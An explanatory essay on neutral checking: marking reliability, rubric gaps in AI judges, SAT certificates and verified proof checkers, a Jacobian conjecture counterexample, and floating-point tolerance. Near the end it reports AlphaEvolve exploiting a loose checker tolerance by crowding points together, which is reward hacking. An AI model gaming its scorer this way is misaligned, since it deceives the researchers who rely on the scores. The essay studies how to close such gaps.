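# Tasks whose correctness can be checked without the grader's judgment

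## What does it mean for a check to leave nothing to the grader?

Some tasks have a fixed procedure for telling right answers from wrong ones, which gives the same result whoever carries it out. Two teachers who check whether 17 × 23 = 391 will both find that it does, even if one is strict and the other lenient. The same teachers may well give an essay different grades without either having made a mistake. This difference matters to anyone who delegates checking, such as an exam board with hundreds of markers or a company that uses one AI system to score the work of another.

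Researchers have measured the spread of essay marks for more than a century. In *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, Brimi (2011) gave one student's essay to teachers in a single American school district who had all taken the same training in marking by seven traits, such as ideas, organization and word choice. Seventy-three of them marked it out of 100, and their marks ranged from 50 to 96. The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi concedes that some teachers' views on abortion may have skewed their marks. The marks may also have varied because Brimi asked each teacher to decide how many points each trait was worth.

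Those private weights are part of the grader's *standard*, which is whatever the grader uses to tell good from bad, written down or not. In 1913 the psychologist Daniel Starch tried to work out how much of the spread in marks came from standards. Ten instructors marked ten English exams, and the probable error (the distance from the average within which half the marks fall) was 5.4 points in 100. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) reports that Starch attributed 2.1 points to the different weights teachers gave to qualities such as content and form, 1.0 to differences in their general standards, and 2.2 to their inability to tell apart papers of nearly equal merit. The first two, which reflect what the teachers valued, make up more than half of the spread.

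Whether graders share a marking rule matters at least as much as the subject they are marking. Starch and his colleague Edward Elliott found that marks varied more in mathematics than in English, contrary to what they had expected. When 138 mathematics teachers marked one geometry paper, the probable error was 7.5, against 4.0 and 4.8 for two English papers. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, report Starch and Elliott's explanation that some teachers took the untidiness of the script into account and others ignored it. In a 1924 study that Brookhart and colleagues summarise, 55 education students marked the same arithmetic paper several times, and their marks drew closer together once they had agreed a point scheme for each problem.

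### Handing over the decision

In an example from Ronald Dworkin, a lieutenant can order a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol or to pick any five he likes. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, interprets the example using Frederick Schauer's idea that rules allocate power, so a vaguer order leaves more of the decision to the person who receives it. A legislature that writes "fair" or "reasonable" into a statute likewise leaves much of the outcome to the agency that applies it.

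Even the tighter order leaves the sergeant to decide whether experience means years in uniform or patrols completed. If the lieutenant had asked for the five men with the most days of service on the company roll, with ties going to the older man, the sergeant's opinions would not have affected the choice, and a clerk could have made it.

A person who delegates by written instruction is in the lieutenant's position, usually without being able to watch. The delegate knows her standards only through the instruction. Where the instruction doesn't cover a case, the delegate applies their own standards, and the verdict looks exactly like one that the instruction settled. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies this in AI systems that act as judges. It uses the term "silent value completion" for when a judge names a winner that the rubric does not determine, without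 stating the extra premise that the choice required.

### A definition

Let S be a specification, meaning a written rule that fixes which answers count as correct. The check that S sets up is *standard-neutral*, or neutral for short, if any two competent graders who follow S return the same verdict on every submission, however much their other standards differ. In symbols, write v_g(x) for the verdict that grader g reaches on submission x by following S. Neutrality requires that

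v_g(x) = v_h(x) for all competent graders g and h and every submission x.

"Competent" must mean only that the grader can read, count and follow each step without a mistake. If it meant that the grader reaches the right verdict, every check would be neutral by definition.

"Every submission" includes unusual ones, such as "391.0" or "CCCXCI" as an answer to 17 × 23. Two teachers told to "accept the right product" could disagree about the Roman numerals. The instruction "accept the digits 3, 9, 1 in that order and nothing else" prevents that disagreement because it rules out both answers.

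The clause about differing standards is there because graders can agree by sharing a leaning, even when the rules leave the answer open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three trained examiners and 26 AI models the same materials from a mock Thai bar exam: the questions, the official marking regulation, model answers and fifteen candidates' answers. On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with one another about as well as the three models the study examined most closely did. On the remaining question, three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the point, and the regulation has no provision for that. One examiner gave such an answer 1 out of 10, and the other two gave it 7 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 scored these answers in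 or near the range of the two generous examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. Three answers are a small sample, but someone who saw only the models' scores would find them close together and might suppose that the regulation had settled the matter. The models shared a leaning that one examiner, following the same regulation, did not have.

Neutrality is always relative to S. Awarding one mark per comma would make essay marking neutral, because every marker would report the same total, but that total would be useless.

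The surest way to make a check neutral is to use what logicians call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions; it produces its result in finitely many steps if carried out without error; a human being could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil; and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity. The word "computer" once meant a clerk who did calculations this way for a living. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, writes that the human computer follows fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". Such a clerk therefore has no occasion to use his own standards.

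Adding detail to a rule does not always leave less to the grader. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, cites studies in which finer grading categories or AI-written elaborations of human rubrics lowered agreement. Presumably each added phrase gave the graders one more thing to interpret.

### Where judgment can remain

Human or machine judgment can still enter at three places: in choosing S, in carrying S out, and in deciding what the verdict shows.

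Pan and colleagues give an example that bears on choosing S. A student asks how to get to campus. Answer A offers two options, walking (free) and the bus (faster for longer trips). Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria: naming two options, mentioning the cost, selecting one option, and using at most 12 words. A passes the first two and B passes the last two. If each criterion A passes has a weight of 0.35 and each criterion B passes has a weight of 0.15, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. Once the pass and fail marks are in, either set of weights gives a perfectly neutral check, but the two checks pick different winners. More careful marking cannot settle which set to use, so somebody has to make a *rule choice*, a decision between specifications that would give different verdicts on the same answers.

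Carrying S out goes wrong in more ordinary ways, such as grader mistakes and software bugs. When the rule has a gap, like the one in the Thai regulation, graders have to fill it themselves as they apply the rule. In a 1925 study that Brookhart and colleagues describe, thirty English teachers marked five compositions twice, two months apart, and a fifth of the compositions moved from pass to fail or back. AI judges can also be affected by how a rubric's levels are numbered. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested this by reversing the numbering while keeping each level's description, so the rule's meaning stayed the same. After the scores were converted back to the original scale, they had shifted by more than the judges' ordinary run-to-run variation.

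Deciding what the verdict shows is the easiest of the three to overlook. A tick beside 391 shows that the product is right, but not that the pupil understands multiplication or did the sum herself. Pan and colleagues measured a similar gap using MultiPref, a collection of human judgments in which four people compare the same two AI-written answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each then gives an overall preference. The researchers applied one mechanical rule: an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When they used a person's own ratings, the rule's winner differed from that person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases. When they used the average of the other three people's ratings, the number rose to 780. They applied the rule exactly both times, so the second set of verdicts correctly reflected the other three people's ratings,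 but it was a poor guide to the remaining person's preference.

### Certificates and the class NP

Many questions take a lot of work to answer, but their answers are quick to check with the right extra information. Someone testing whether 391 is prime may try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 before finding that 17 divides it. If they are given the 17, they need only one division to confirm that 391 is not prime. The 17 is a *certificate*, which is information that comes with an answer and lets others confirm it quickly.

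Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has an exact version of this idea. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, starts from a checking relation R(x, y), where x is the question and y a proposed certificate. Write L for the set of questions whose answer is yes, and |x| for the length of x in symbols. The problem belongs to the class NP if there are a relation R and a constant k such that, for every x,

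x is in L exactly when some y with |y| ≤ |x|^k satisfies R(x, y),

and if a program can decide R(x, y) in a number of steps that some fixed polynomial in |x| bounds. In words: every yes has a reasonably short certificate, no false yes has one, and the checking is fast.

For composite numbers, Cook's relation R(a, b) holds when 1 < b < a and b divides a, as with the pair (391, 17). The certificate b never has more digits than a, and long division of an n-digit number takes roughly n² digit operations at most. For a 200-digit number, that is tens of thousands of operations, whereas trying every possible divisor could mean going up to 10^100. Better methods than trial division exist, and a fast algorithm can tell that a number is composite without finding a divisor, but Cook describes a polynomial-time method for finding one as unlikely. Whether every problem with quickly checkable certificates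 can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

Under this definition, one y that passes proves that the answer is yes, but one that fails leaves the question open. For example, 7 does not divide 391, but 391 is still composite. The checker is correct to reject 7, and a reader who took that rejection as proof that 391 is prime would be misinterpreting the result.

### Neutral, cheap, true, important

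Fast checking is a large part of what makes NP useful, but a check can be neutral without being fast. The truth-table test, for example, checks whether a formula of propositional logic is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever the values of its variables. The test goes through every combination of values, and a formula with n variables has 2^n of them. At 60 variables that is more than 10^18 rows, which would take about 36 years on a computer that handles a billion rows a second. Any two graders who finished the test would agree. Polynomial time does not guarantee speed either. Cook points out that a program needing n^100 steps could never run even on an input of size 10. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists both speed and agreement on what counts as good among the things that make a task verifiable. It also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers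 takes about as much work as adding them.

A neutral check can also be wrong. If an answer key misprints 17 × 23 as 381, every marker who follows it will pass 381 and fail the correct answer, 391. Reference answers are often less clear-cut than this because they record somebody's judgment. When Ofqual, England's exam regulator, studied marking, the "correct" grade was the one that senior examiners had agreed. Tes' *Markers disagree with 'correct' grades on half of English literature exam papers* put a pupil's chance of receiving that grade at just over 50 per cent in English literature and around 85 per cent in physics. Yet FE News quotes Ofqual as accepting that two examiners can give "different but appropriate marks to the same answer". Comparing a grade with the senior examiners' grade is neutral, but it doesn't show whether theirs was the only defensible one.

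A question can also have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's standards, yet have no general method for checking it. A given program on a given input either stops eventually or runs forever, but Turing proved that no single procedure gives the correct yes or no for every program. A partial check is to run the program for y steps and see whether it has stopped. This check is neutral, and every program that halts will pass it for some y. However, nobody can work out in advance, for programs in general, how large y must be. If a program is still running after a million steps, two graders can agree only that it hasn't stopped yet.

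A criterion's importance is also separate from how much judgment it takes to check. In the campus example, the 12-word limit requires the least judgment of any criterion on the list, once the graders agree on what counts as a word. The student would probably consider it the least important, since a correct 15-word answer would fail it while a 12-word answer that sends her to the wrong campus would pass.

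## Why do all graders agree about a proposed solution to a SAT problem?

A *Boolean satisfiability* (SAT) problem is a list of conditions on variables that are each true or false. A solution is a choice of values that meets every condition. To check a proposed solution, a grader has to work out only one row of a truth table. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to look for faults in hardware and software, and mathematicians have used them to settle several open problems.

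Each condition is a *clause*, a list of *literals* at least one of which must be true. A literal is a variable or its negation. The whole specification is to accept the assignment of values if it makes at least one literal in every clause true, and otherwise to reject it.

The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), a page of instructions for a recurring contest between solvers, gives an example with four variables and eight clauses. Numbers stand for the variables and a minus sign means "not", so 1 2 −3 means "x1 is true, or x2 is true, or x3 is false". Suppose somebody proposes a solution that makes x1 false and x2 and x4 true, and gives x3 no value.

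| No. | Clause | A literal that comes out true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 −3 | x2 |
| 2 | −1 −2 3 | not x1 |
| 3 | 2 3 −4 | x2 |
| 4 | −2 −3 4 | x4 |
| 5 | 1 3 4 | x4 |
| 6 | −1 −3 −4 | not x1 |
| 7 | −1 2 4 | not x1 |
| 8 | 1 −2 −4 | none |

The proposal fails because it does not satisfy the eighth clause, which requires x1 to be true, x2 to be false or x4 to be false. The value of x3 does not affect this clause.

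A grader reads at most 24 literals to reach this verdict, and for longer formulas the work grows in proportion to the formula's length. At each step, the grader reads a literal and looks up the value of its variable. Graders agree because none of these steps requires judgment. The specification doesn't allow partial credit, so even a lenient grader must reject an assignment that satisfies only seven of the eight clauses.

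### Finding a solution

The obvious way to find a solution is to try all 2^n assignments to the formula's n variables. Solvers do much better on many practical problems, but for decades computer scientists assumed that some formulas would always take exponential time. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi made this assumption precise for 3SAT, in which clauses have at most three literals. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3SAT formula with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps.

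The hypothesis is false. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, their blog on the field, carried the news on 28 October 2026 under the title "The Exponential Time Refutation". As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic can count a formula's solutions in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps.

For large n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But it is larger than n to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. The Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, an older and weaker conjecture, rules out only running times whose exponent is at most n to such a power, so it remains plausible.

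The new algorithms are not practical as they stand. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates how many variables a formula must have before the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier methods. For general 3SAT, the threshold was about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and Majdoddin's improvements lower it to about 2^(8.6 × 10^9), a number with some 2.6 billion digits. A faster way of finding solutions does not change how a grader checks an assignment, which still involves looking up the same literals.

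### Showing that there is no solution

A failed assignment, like the failed divisor 7, leaves the question open. The eight clauses above in fact have no solution at all. With four variables, a patient grader can confirm this by hand. Each clause rules out two of the sixteen assignments, and no two clauses rule out the same one, so nothing is left. (Every assignment therefore fails exactly one clause, and a grader who did give partial credit would have to award all sixteen the same seven out of eight.)

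A formula with hundreds of variables has too many assignments to list, so solvers produce a different kind of certificate. The one on the competition's page has four lines: the clause 1 2, the clause 1, the clause 2, and a clause with no literals. Each line is a new clause that the checker may add to the formula once the clause passes a test.

The test relies on *unit propagation*. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining literal has to be true. This may force the value of another literal, and the checker continues until nothing more follows or it reaches a conflict, which is a clause whose literals are all false. To test a new clause, the checker assumes that all the clause's literals are false and propagates. If this leads to a conflict, no solution can make the clause false, so adding it loses no solutions. This method is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP.

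For the first line, the checker assumes that x1 and x2 are both false. Clause 1 then forces x3 to be false, clause 3 forces x4 to be false, and clause 5 has no true literal left. The checker tests each later line the same way and may also use the lines before it.

| Line | New clause | Supposition | Forced values, with their source | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 | x1 and x2 false | x3 false (clause 1), x4 false (clause 3) | 5 |
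| 2 | 1 | x1 false | x2 true (line 1), x4 false (clause 8), x3 true (clause 5) | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | x2 false | x1 true (line 2), x4 true (clause 7), x3 true (clause 3) | 6 |
| 4 | empty | none | x1 true (line 2), x2 true (line 3), x3 true (clause 2), x4 true (clause 4) | 6 |

No assignment can satisfy an empty clause. Since none of the additions lost a solution, the original formula had none to lose.

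Most solvers learn clauses like these as they search, so they can write a proof by logging them in order. But the proofs can be long. An assignment is never longer than the list of variables, whereas nobody knows how to give every unsatisfiable formula a short certificate, and most complexity theorists doubt that it is possible. (A full record of a run of one of the October 2026 algorithms would count as a certificate, so subexponential ones exist in principle.) In the 2014 SAT Competition, a few runs produced proofs that exceeded the local storage limit of 100 gigabytes, and the competition responded by supporting a more compact binary format.

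That format is a version of DRAT, the standard language for such proofs. DRAT adds two things to RUP. The first is deletion. A line that starts with "d" removes a clause, so the checker has fewer clauses to search. Once the example's proof has added 1 2, it can delete 1 2 −3, because any assignment that satisfies the shorter clause also satisfies the longer one.

DRAT also accepts some clauses that fail the RUP test. The page's DRAT proof of the same formula begins with the clause 1, which says that x1 is true. This clause fails the RUP test because supposing that x1 is false forces no other variable. The checker then looks at each clause that contains −1, namely clauses 2, 6 and 7. For clause 2, it supposes that x1 and the clause's other literals are false, so x2 is true and x3 is false. Clause 5 then forces x4 to be true, and clause 8 fails. So in any solution with x1 false, something other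 than −1 already satisfies clause 2, and the clause would still be satisfied if x1 were switched to true. The same holds for clauses 6 and 7. Adding the new clause might therefore remove some solutions, but it can't remove all of them, so if no solutions remain, the original formula had none.

A DRAT checker spends most of its time searching for the clauses that force the next value. LRAT, a more detailed format, lists them. In LRAT, the first line of the example would include the hint "1, 3, 5", and the checker would only have to confirm that those three clauses justify the line. The added detail makes files larger but lets checkers be simpler. The slides *Efficient Certificate Checking* compare the formats on one Sudoku-based formula, whose proof took up 21 gigabytes in DRAT and 70 in LRAT. After trimming, which removes steps not needed for the final contradiction, solving and checking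 took a total of 11,252 seconds with DRAT and 6,263 with LRAT.

### What a verified checker guarantees

A 70-gigabyte proof has to be checked by a program, and programs can have bugs. *The GRAT Tool Chain* mentions several bugs, most of them already fixed, in drat-trim, a checker for DRAT proofs. A faulty checker might accept an invalid proof (a *false accept*) or reject a valid one (a *false reject*).

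The SAT Competition checks proofs in two stages to avoid accepting an invalid one. First, a fast, unverified program fills in the missing detail, much as LRAT hints do. A second, simpler program then checks the detailed proof and should catch any mistake the first one made. Its developers have proved it correct with a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking mathematical proofs, though proof assistants can have bugs too.

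CakePB, the verified half of one such pair, has a narrower guarantee than "correct" suggests. According to *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026), if CakePB prints its success message, then the input file contains a properly formatted formula that has no solution. The theorem behind this guarantee assumes that the machine code runs on a correctly set up x64 computer, so the hardware and operating system belong to the *trusted base*, the things that must be right for the verdict to be right. A success message is therefore strong evidence that the formula has no solution. The theorem also allows CakePB to run out of memory and report an error instead, so an error message may not show whether the formula has a solution.

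*Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* explicitly makes the same trade-off for another checker. It defines clauses, formulas and satisfiability in a few lines that a reader can inspect, and it proves that the checker accepts only formulas without a solution. It uses a large set of benchmarks to test, rather than prove, that the checker accepts all valid certificates, arguing that a solver might fail to produce a valid certificate anyway.

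There has been some doubt about what counts as a valid DRAT proof. According to *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking*, existing tools depart from the format's written specification to run faster, and the specification and the tools' version of the format each allow some proofs that the other rejects. Much of the difference arises because DRAT checkers typically ignore instructions to delete clauses with a single literal. Keeping such a clause makes some later RUP steps easier to pass, but it can also make a step like the one that added the clause 1 above fail, because the checker has one more clause to test. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo (2020), in *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken*, found that a large fraction of the proofs from the preceding competition violated the written specification.

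Whether to follow the specification or the tools is a choice of rule, but a fairly harmless one, because neither version accepts a proof that a solvable formula has no solution. Checkers also differ in whether they repair incomplete proofs. Anders and colleagues note that DRAT checkers usually add missing single-literal clauses without reporting it, whereas VeriPB, which prepares proofs for CakePB, does not add them.

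### From verdicts to a ranking

The organizers of the SAT Competition use these verdicts to award prizes, which requires further rules. In 2025, solvers had 5,000 seconds to solve a formula and checkers had 45,000 to check the proof (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). If the checker runs out of time, the formula counts as "not solved", even though nobody has found an error in the proof. Entrants chose between three verified checkers, cake_lpr, GRAT and the VeriPB–CakePB pair, and the 2026 competition offers the same choice. The organizers disqualify a solver if it reports a wrong assignment or if the checker its entrant chose finds a proof incorrect. Under the competition rules, a disqualified solver cannot win any award.

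The organizers decide almost everything described above except whether an assignment satisfies a formula. They could allow more time for checking, require everybody to use the same checker, or strike out a wrong answer without disqualifying the solver that gave it. Such decisions can change which results count. On the Sudoku formula, the solver took 4,801 seconds while logging a DRAT proof and 5,100 while logging an LRAT proof. With a limit of 5,000 seconds on solving alone, only the DRAT run would count on that machine, even though the LRAT run finished far sooner once checking was included. Codel and colleagues raise the possibility of a track that adds solving and checking times together.

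The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. The competition's score combines running time with a penalty of twice the time limit for each unsolved formula, and the lowest score wins. Among parallel solvers working on satisfiable formulas in 2025, PL-PRS-Kissat won with 171 solved. PRS-SC25-SBVA solved 172 but came third because it was slower. If the organizers had counted only solved formulas, it would have finished ahead of PL-PRS-Kissat, with the same verdict on every formula.

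According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page for 2026, solvers in the main track must provide certificates for both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers, but parallel solvers must provide only satisfying assignments, so their "unsatisfiable" answers can come without a proof. One obstacle to producing proofs in parallel solvers has been the volume of reasoning that many cooperating processes generate. SAtRes (2026), a research group on SAT solving, has presented a format that lets these processes write and check proofs in parallel.

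Memory can also decide a result. If a checker crashes for lack of memory, the solver loses the point even though the checker has not rejected the proof. Developers had been used to machines with 128 gigabytes, but in 2025 the main track moved to machines with 30. Several runs crashed at around 20 gigabytes, some while reading huge formulas and others while checking big proofs. The 2026 rules set the limit at 32 gigabytes.

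Even for a satisfying assignment, the organizers have to specify the answer's format. It goes on lines that start with "v", hold at most 4,096 characters each and finish with a zero. The solver may leave variables out as long as at least one true literal from every clause appears. If the example lacked its eighth clause, the answer −1 2 4 would pass without mentioning x3, but a rule requiring a value for every variable would reject it. A separate line must read exactly "s SATISFIABLE". The organizers' slides on standardizing the output misspell that word, an error a human reader will hardly notice, but a script looking for the exact text would reject it.

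### From a question to a formula

People usually write a formula to answer some other question, and their translation of that question, called the *encoding*, can be wrong even when the check is perfect. Suppose the four variables record whether Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev are coming to dinner. The eighth clause, 1 −2 −4, then means that if Ben and Dev both come, Ann must come too. A host who types 4 instead of −4 gets a formula that does have a solution, in which Ben and Dev come without Ann. Every grader will agree that this guest list satisfies the formula, even though it breaks the host's rule.

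In research, the translation can be far more intricate. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) examines Heule and Scheucher's result that among any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, some six form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. There are infinitely many ways to place 30 points, so the encoding ignores exact positions. For each three points, it uses one true-or-false variable to record whether the path from the first through the second to the third turns clockwise or counterclockwise. Any set of 30 points without an empty hexagon would yield an assignment that satisfies the formula, so if the formula has no solution, no such set exists.

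If the solver had found a satisfying assignment, all graders would have agreed that it satisfied the formula. The question about hexagons would still have been open, because the assignment might have described a pattern of turns that no real points can produce.

Heule and Scheucher had only sketched why their encoding was correct. Subercaseaux and colleagues spent about 300 hours proving it in the proof assistant Lean and found two mistakes in the process. The first was a small error in the argument, where Heule and Scheucher had wrongly assumed that the ratio x/y increases for points in counterclockwise order, when only the slope y/x does. The second was a typo in one stated condition, which the original program had implemented correctly. The theorem still holds despite both mistakes. A DRAT or LRAT checker could not have exposed either one, because it starts from the finished formula.

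They then repeated the computation, splitting the formula into 312,418 subproblems. Storing hundreds of terabytes of proofs was impractical, so cake_lpr checked the LRAT proofs as the solver produced them. This took nearly 25,900 hours of processor time. A 20-second run on one further formula confirmed that the subproblems covered every case.

The researchers entered the formula's unsatisfiability into Lean as an axiom instead of having Lean check the solver's proofs, so a reader has to trust that the formula Lean generated is the one that cake_lpr checked. The reader must also accept that the definitions in Lean capture what "convex" and "empty" mean. The researchers made this easier by using the geometric definitions in Lean's standard mathematical library. An earlier verified proof by Marić, that any 17 points with no three on a line include the corners of a convex hexagon, defined convexity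 in terms of the turns, so a sceptic had to work out by hand that this matched the geometry. Marić's verified encoder was also so slow that he wrote another in C++ and compared its code with the verified version by eye.

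## When does exact arithmetic settle a question?

Checking the hexagon result took nearly 25,900 hours of processor time, but a patient reader can check the counterexample that refuted the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 by hand, because the check needs only fractions and school algebra.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take the coordinates of a point and compute a new point from them by adding and multiplying. A map can be undone only if it never sends two points to the same place. The *Jacobian determinant*, calculated at each point, measures how the map stretches or squashes the space around that point. Where it isn't zero, the map sends different points to different places, provided they are close enough together. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first.

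Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* traces the two-dimensional version to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and the general one to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. Several mathematicians claimed proofs, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, and each proof turned out to contain a subtle error. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote it out on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With x, y and z for the old coordinates and u, v and w for the new ones, the map is

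u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y vanishes, so u = −1/4, v = 0 and w = 0.

At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and y² is 9/4. Then

u = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

v = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

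w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), and it sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) there too. The output alone doesn't determine which of the three points it came from, so the map has no inverse.

### Why the determinant is −2 everywhere

The other half of the check is the determinant. It comes from nine partial derivatives, which record how fast each new coordinate changes as each old one changes. On the z-axis, where x and y are both 0, they are simple:

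| | as x changes | as y changes | as z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v | 3z | 1 | 0 |
| w | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A 3 × 3 determinant adds and subtracts six products, each with one entry from every row and every column. Here the only nonzero product is 1 × 1 × 2, and it is subtracted, so the determinant is −2 whatever z is. This means the map doubles the volume of any tiny region and turns it into its mirror image. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), expanding along the top row gives 9/4 + 9/4 − 13/2, which is also −2.

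To check all points at once, a grader expands the determinant with x, y and z left as variables and finds that every term except the constant cancels. Tao calls this a massive miracle. The determinant could have had degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, all of which have to be zero. (The post has 1,299, but 21 × 20 × 19 / 6 − 1 is 1,329. The error doesn't affect the argument.) Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find such a map.

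Spot checks can also settle a question if there are enough of them. A polynomial in three variables of degree at most 18 that equals −2 at every point of a 19 × 19 × 19 grid must equal −2 everywhere, so 6,859 exact evaluations are enough to prove that it is constant.

Few people will want to do this by hand, but software can do it. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code that verifies the map. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the nine derivatives are right, the determinant is always −2, the three points are distinct and map to the same point, and the map has no polynomial inverse. They also proved that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. They report that a verification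 in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement. These checks don't bear on the two-dimensional conjecture, which remains open.

### Rounding and tolerance

These checks all agree because arithmetic with integers and fractions has one right answer. Every fraction has a single form in lowest terms, so two graders who reach −1/4 by different methods will write the same answer. But exact numbers can get long. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 has the denominator 15,519,504.

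Most scientific software therefore uses *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits (about 16 in the usual "double precision") and round after each operation. Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes to 0, because the sum in parentheses rounds back to 10^16. Subtracting first gives 1. A program that splits a long sum among several processors may add the terms in a different order on each run, so its result can vary.

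A specification could make the check neutral by fixing the number format and the order of every step, but every machine might then return 0 when the true answer is 1.

Rounding also interferes with equality tests. Rods of length 0.1 and 0.2, laid end to end, exactly fill a slot of length 0.3. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, so a strict program will report that the rods don't fit. To avoid such false rejects, programmers allow a small *tolerance*, whose size someone has to choose.

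Two circles of radius 0.1 whose centres are 0.1999995 apart overlap by 5 × 10^−7. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) compares the checkers of three systems that use language models to search for ways of packing circles into a square. The tolerance is 10^−6 in OpenEvolve's checker, 10^−7 in ShinkaEvolve's and zero in AlphaEvolve's. OpenEvolve's checker would pass these two circles and the other checkers would reject them, even with all three working as intended.

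The goal in these packing problems is to maximize the sum of the radii, and the choice of tolerance can change that sum by more than the margin that sets a new record. Given any valid packing of 26 circles, a tolerance of 10^−6 allows every radius to grow by half that amount without moving any circle, which adds 1.3 × 10^−5 to the score. ShinkaEvolve reports two values for its packing, one with its tolerance and one without.

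*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents compete on open mathematical problems. Its agents raised the record for 21 circles in a rectangle from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. A tolerance of 10^−7 would raise the score by more than eight times that improvement. The site requires a new leader to win by a minimum margin, partly to keep floating-point discrepancies from changing the rankings.

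The checker in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) has zero tolerance and shares no code with the program that searches for packings. It also shrinks the circles slightly to remove the effects of rounding. In the example above, subtracting 2.5 × 10^−7 from each radius would be enough to remove the overlap and would lower the score slightly.

### Searches that exploit the tolerance

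The Jacobian check would be worthless with a tolerance, because it would accept false counterexamples to the conjecture. For example, the identity map leaves every point where it is, and its Jacobian determinant is 1 everywhere. Two points 10^−9 apart stay 10^−9 apart, so a checker that treats results within 10^−6 of each other as equal would treat the two points as having the same image and accept the map as a counterexample.

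AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, used much the same trick. Its language model writes and revises programs that search for mathematical objects, and a scoring program selects which of them to build on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on 67 problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem.

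One of the problems, from Paul Erdős, is whether there is a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Tao, who worked on the project, describes the attempt in a blog post copied online as *math discovery at scale*. The first checker accepted distances as equal if they matched to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in virtually the same place, so the checker treated their distances as equal. To penalize crowding, the team changed the score by dividing the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

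The new score removed any gain from the trick but still relied on rounded numbers. Georgiev and colleagues switched to exact arithmetic for another problem, which was to arrange points and lines in the plane so that as many points as possible lie on the lines. A point can miss a line by less than the rounding error, so floating-point arithmetic cannot establish whether the point lies on it. They therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions. Anyone can then confirm that (6, 3) lies on y = x/3 + 1 and that (6, 4) does not.

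Requiring whole-number coordinates repaired the check but also narrowed the question. Some arrangements of points and lines can't be drawn on a whole-number grid, so no searcher can find them under this rule.

### From almost valid to valid

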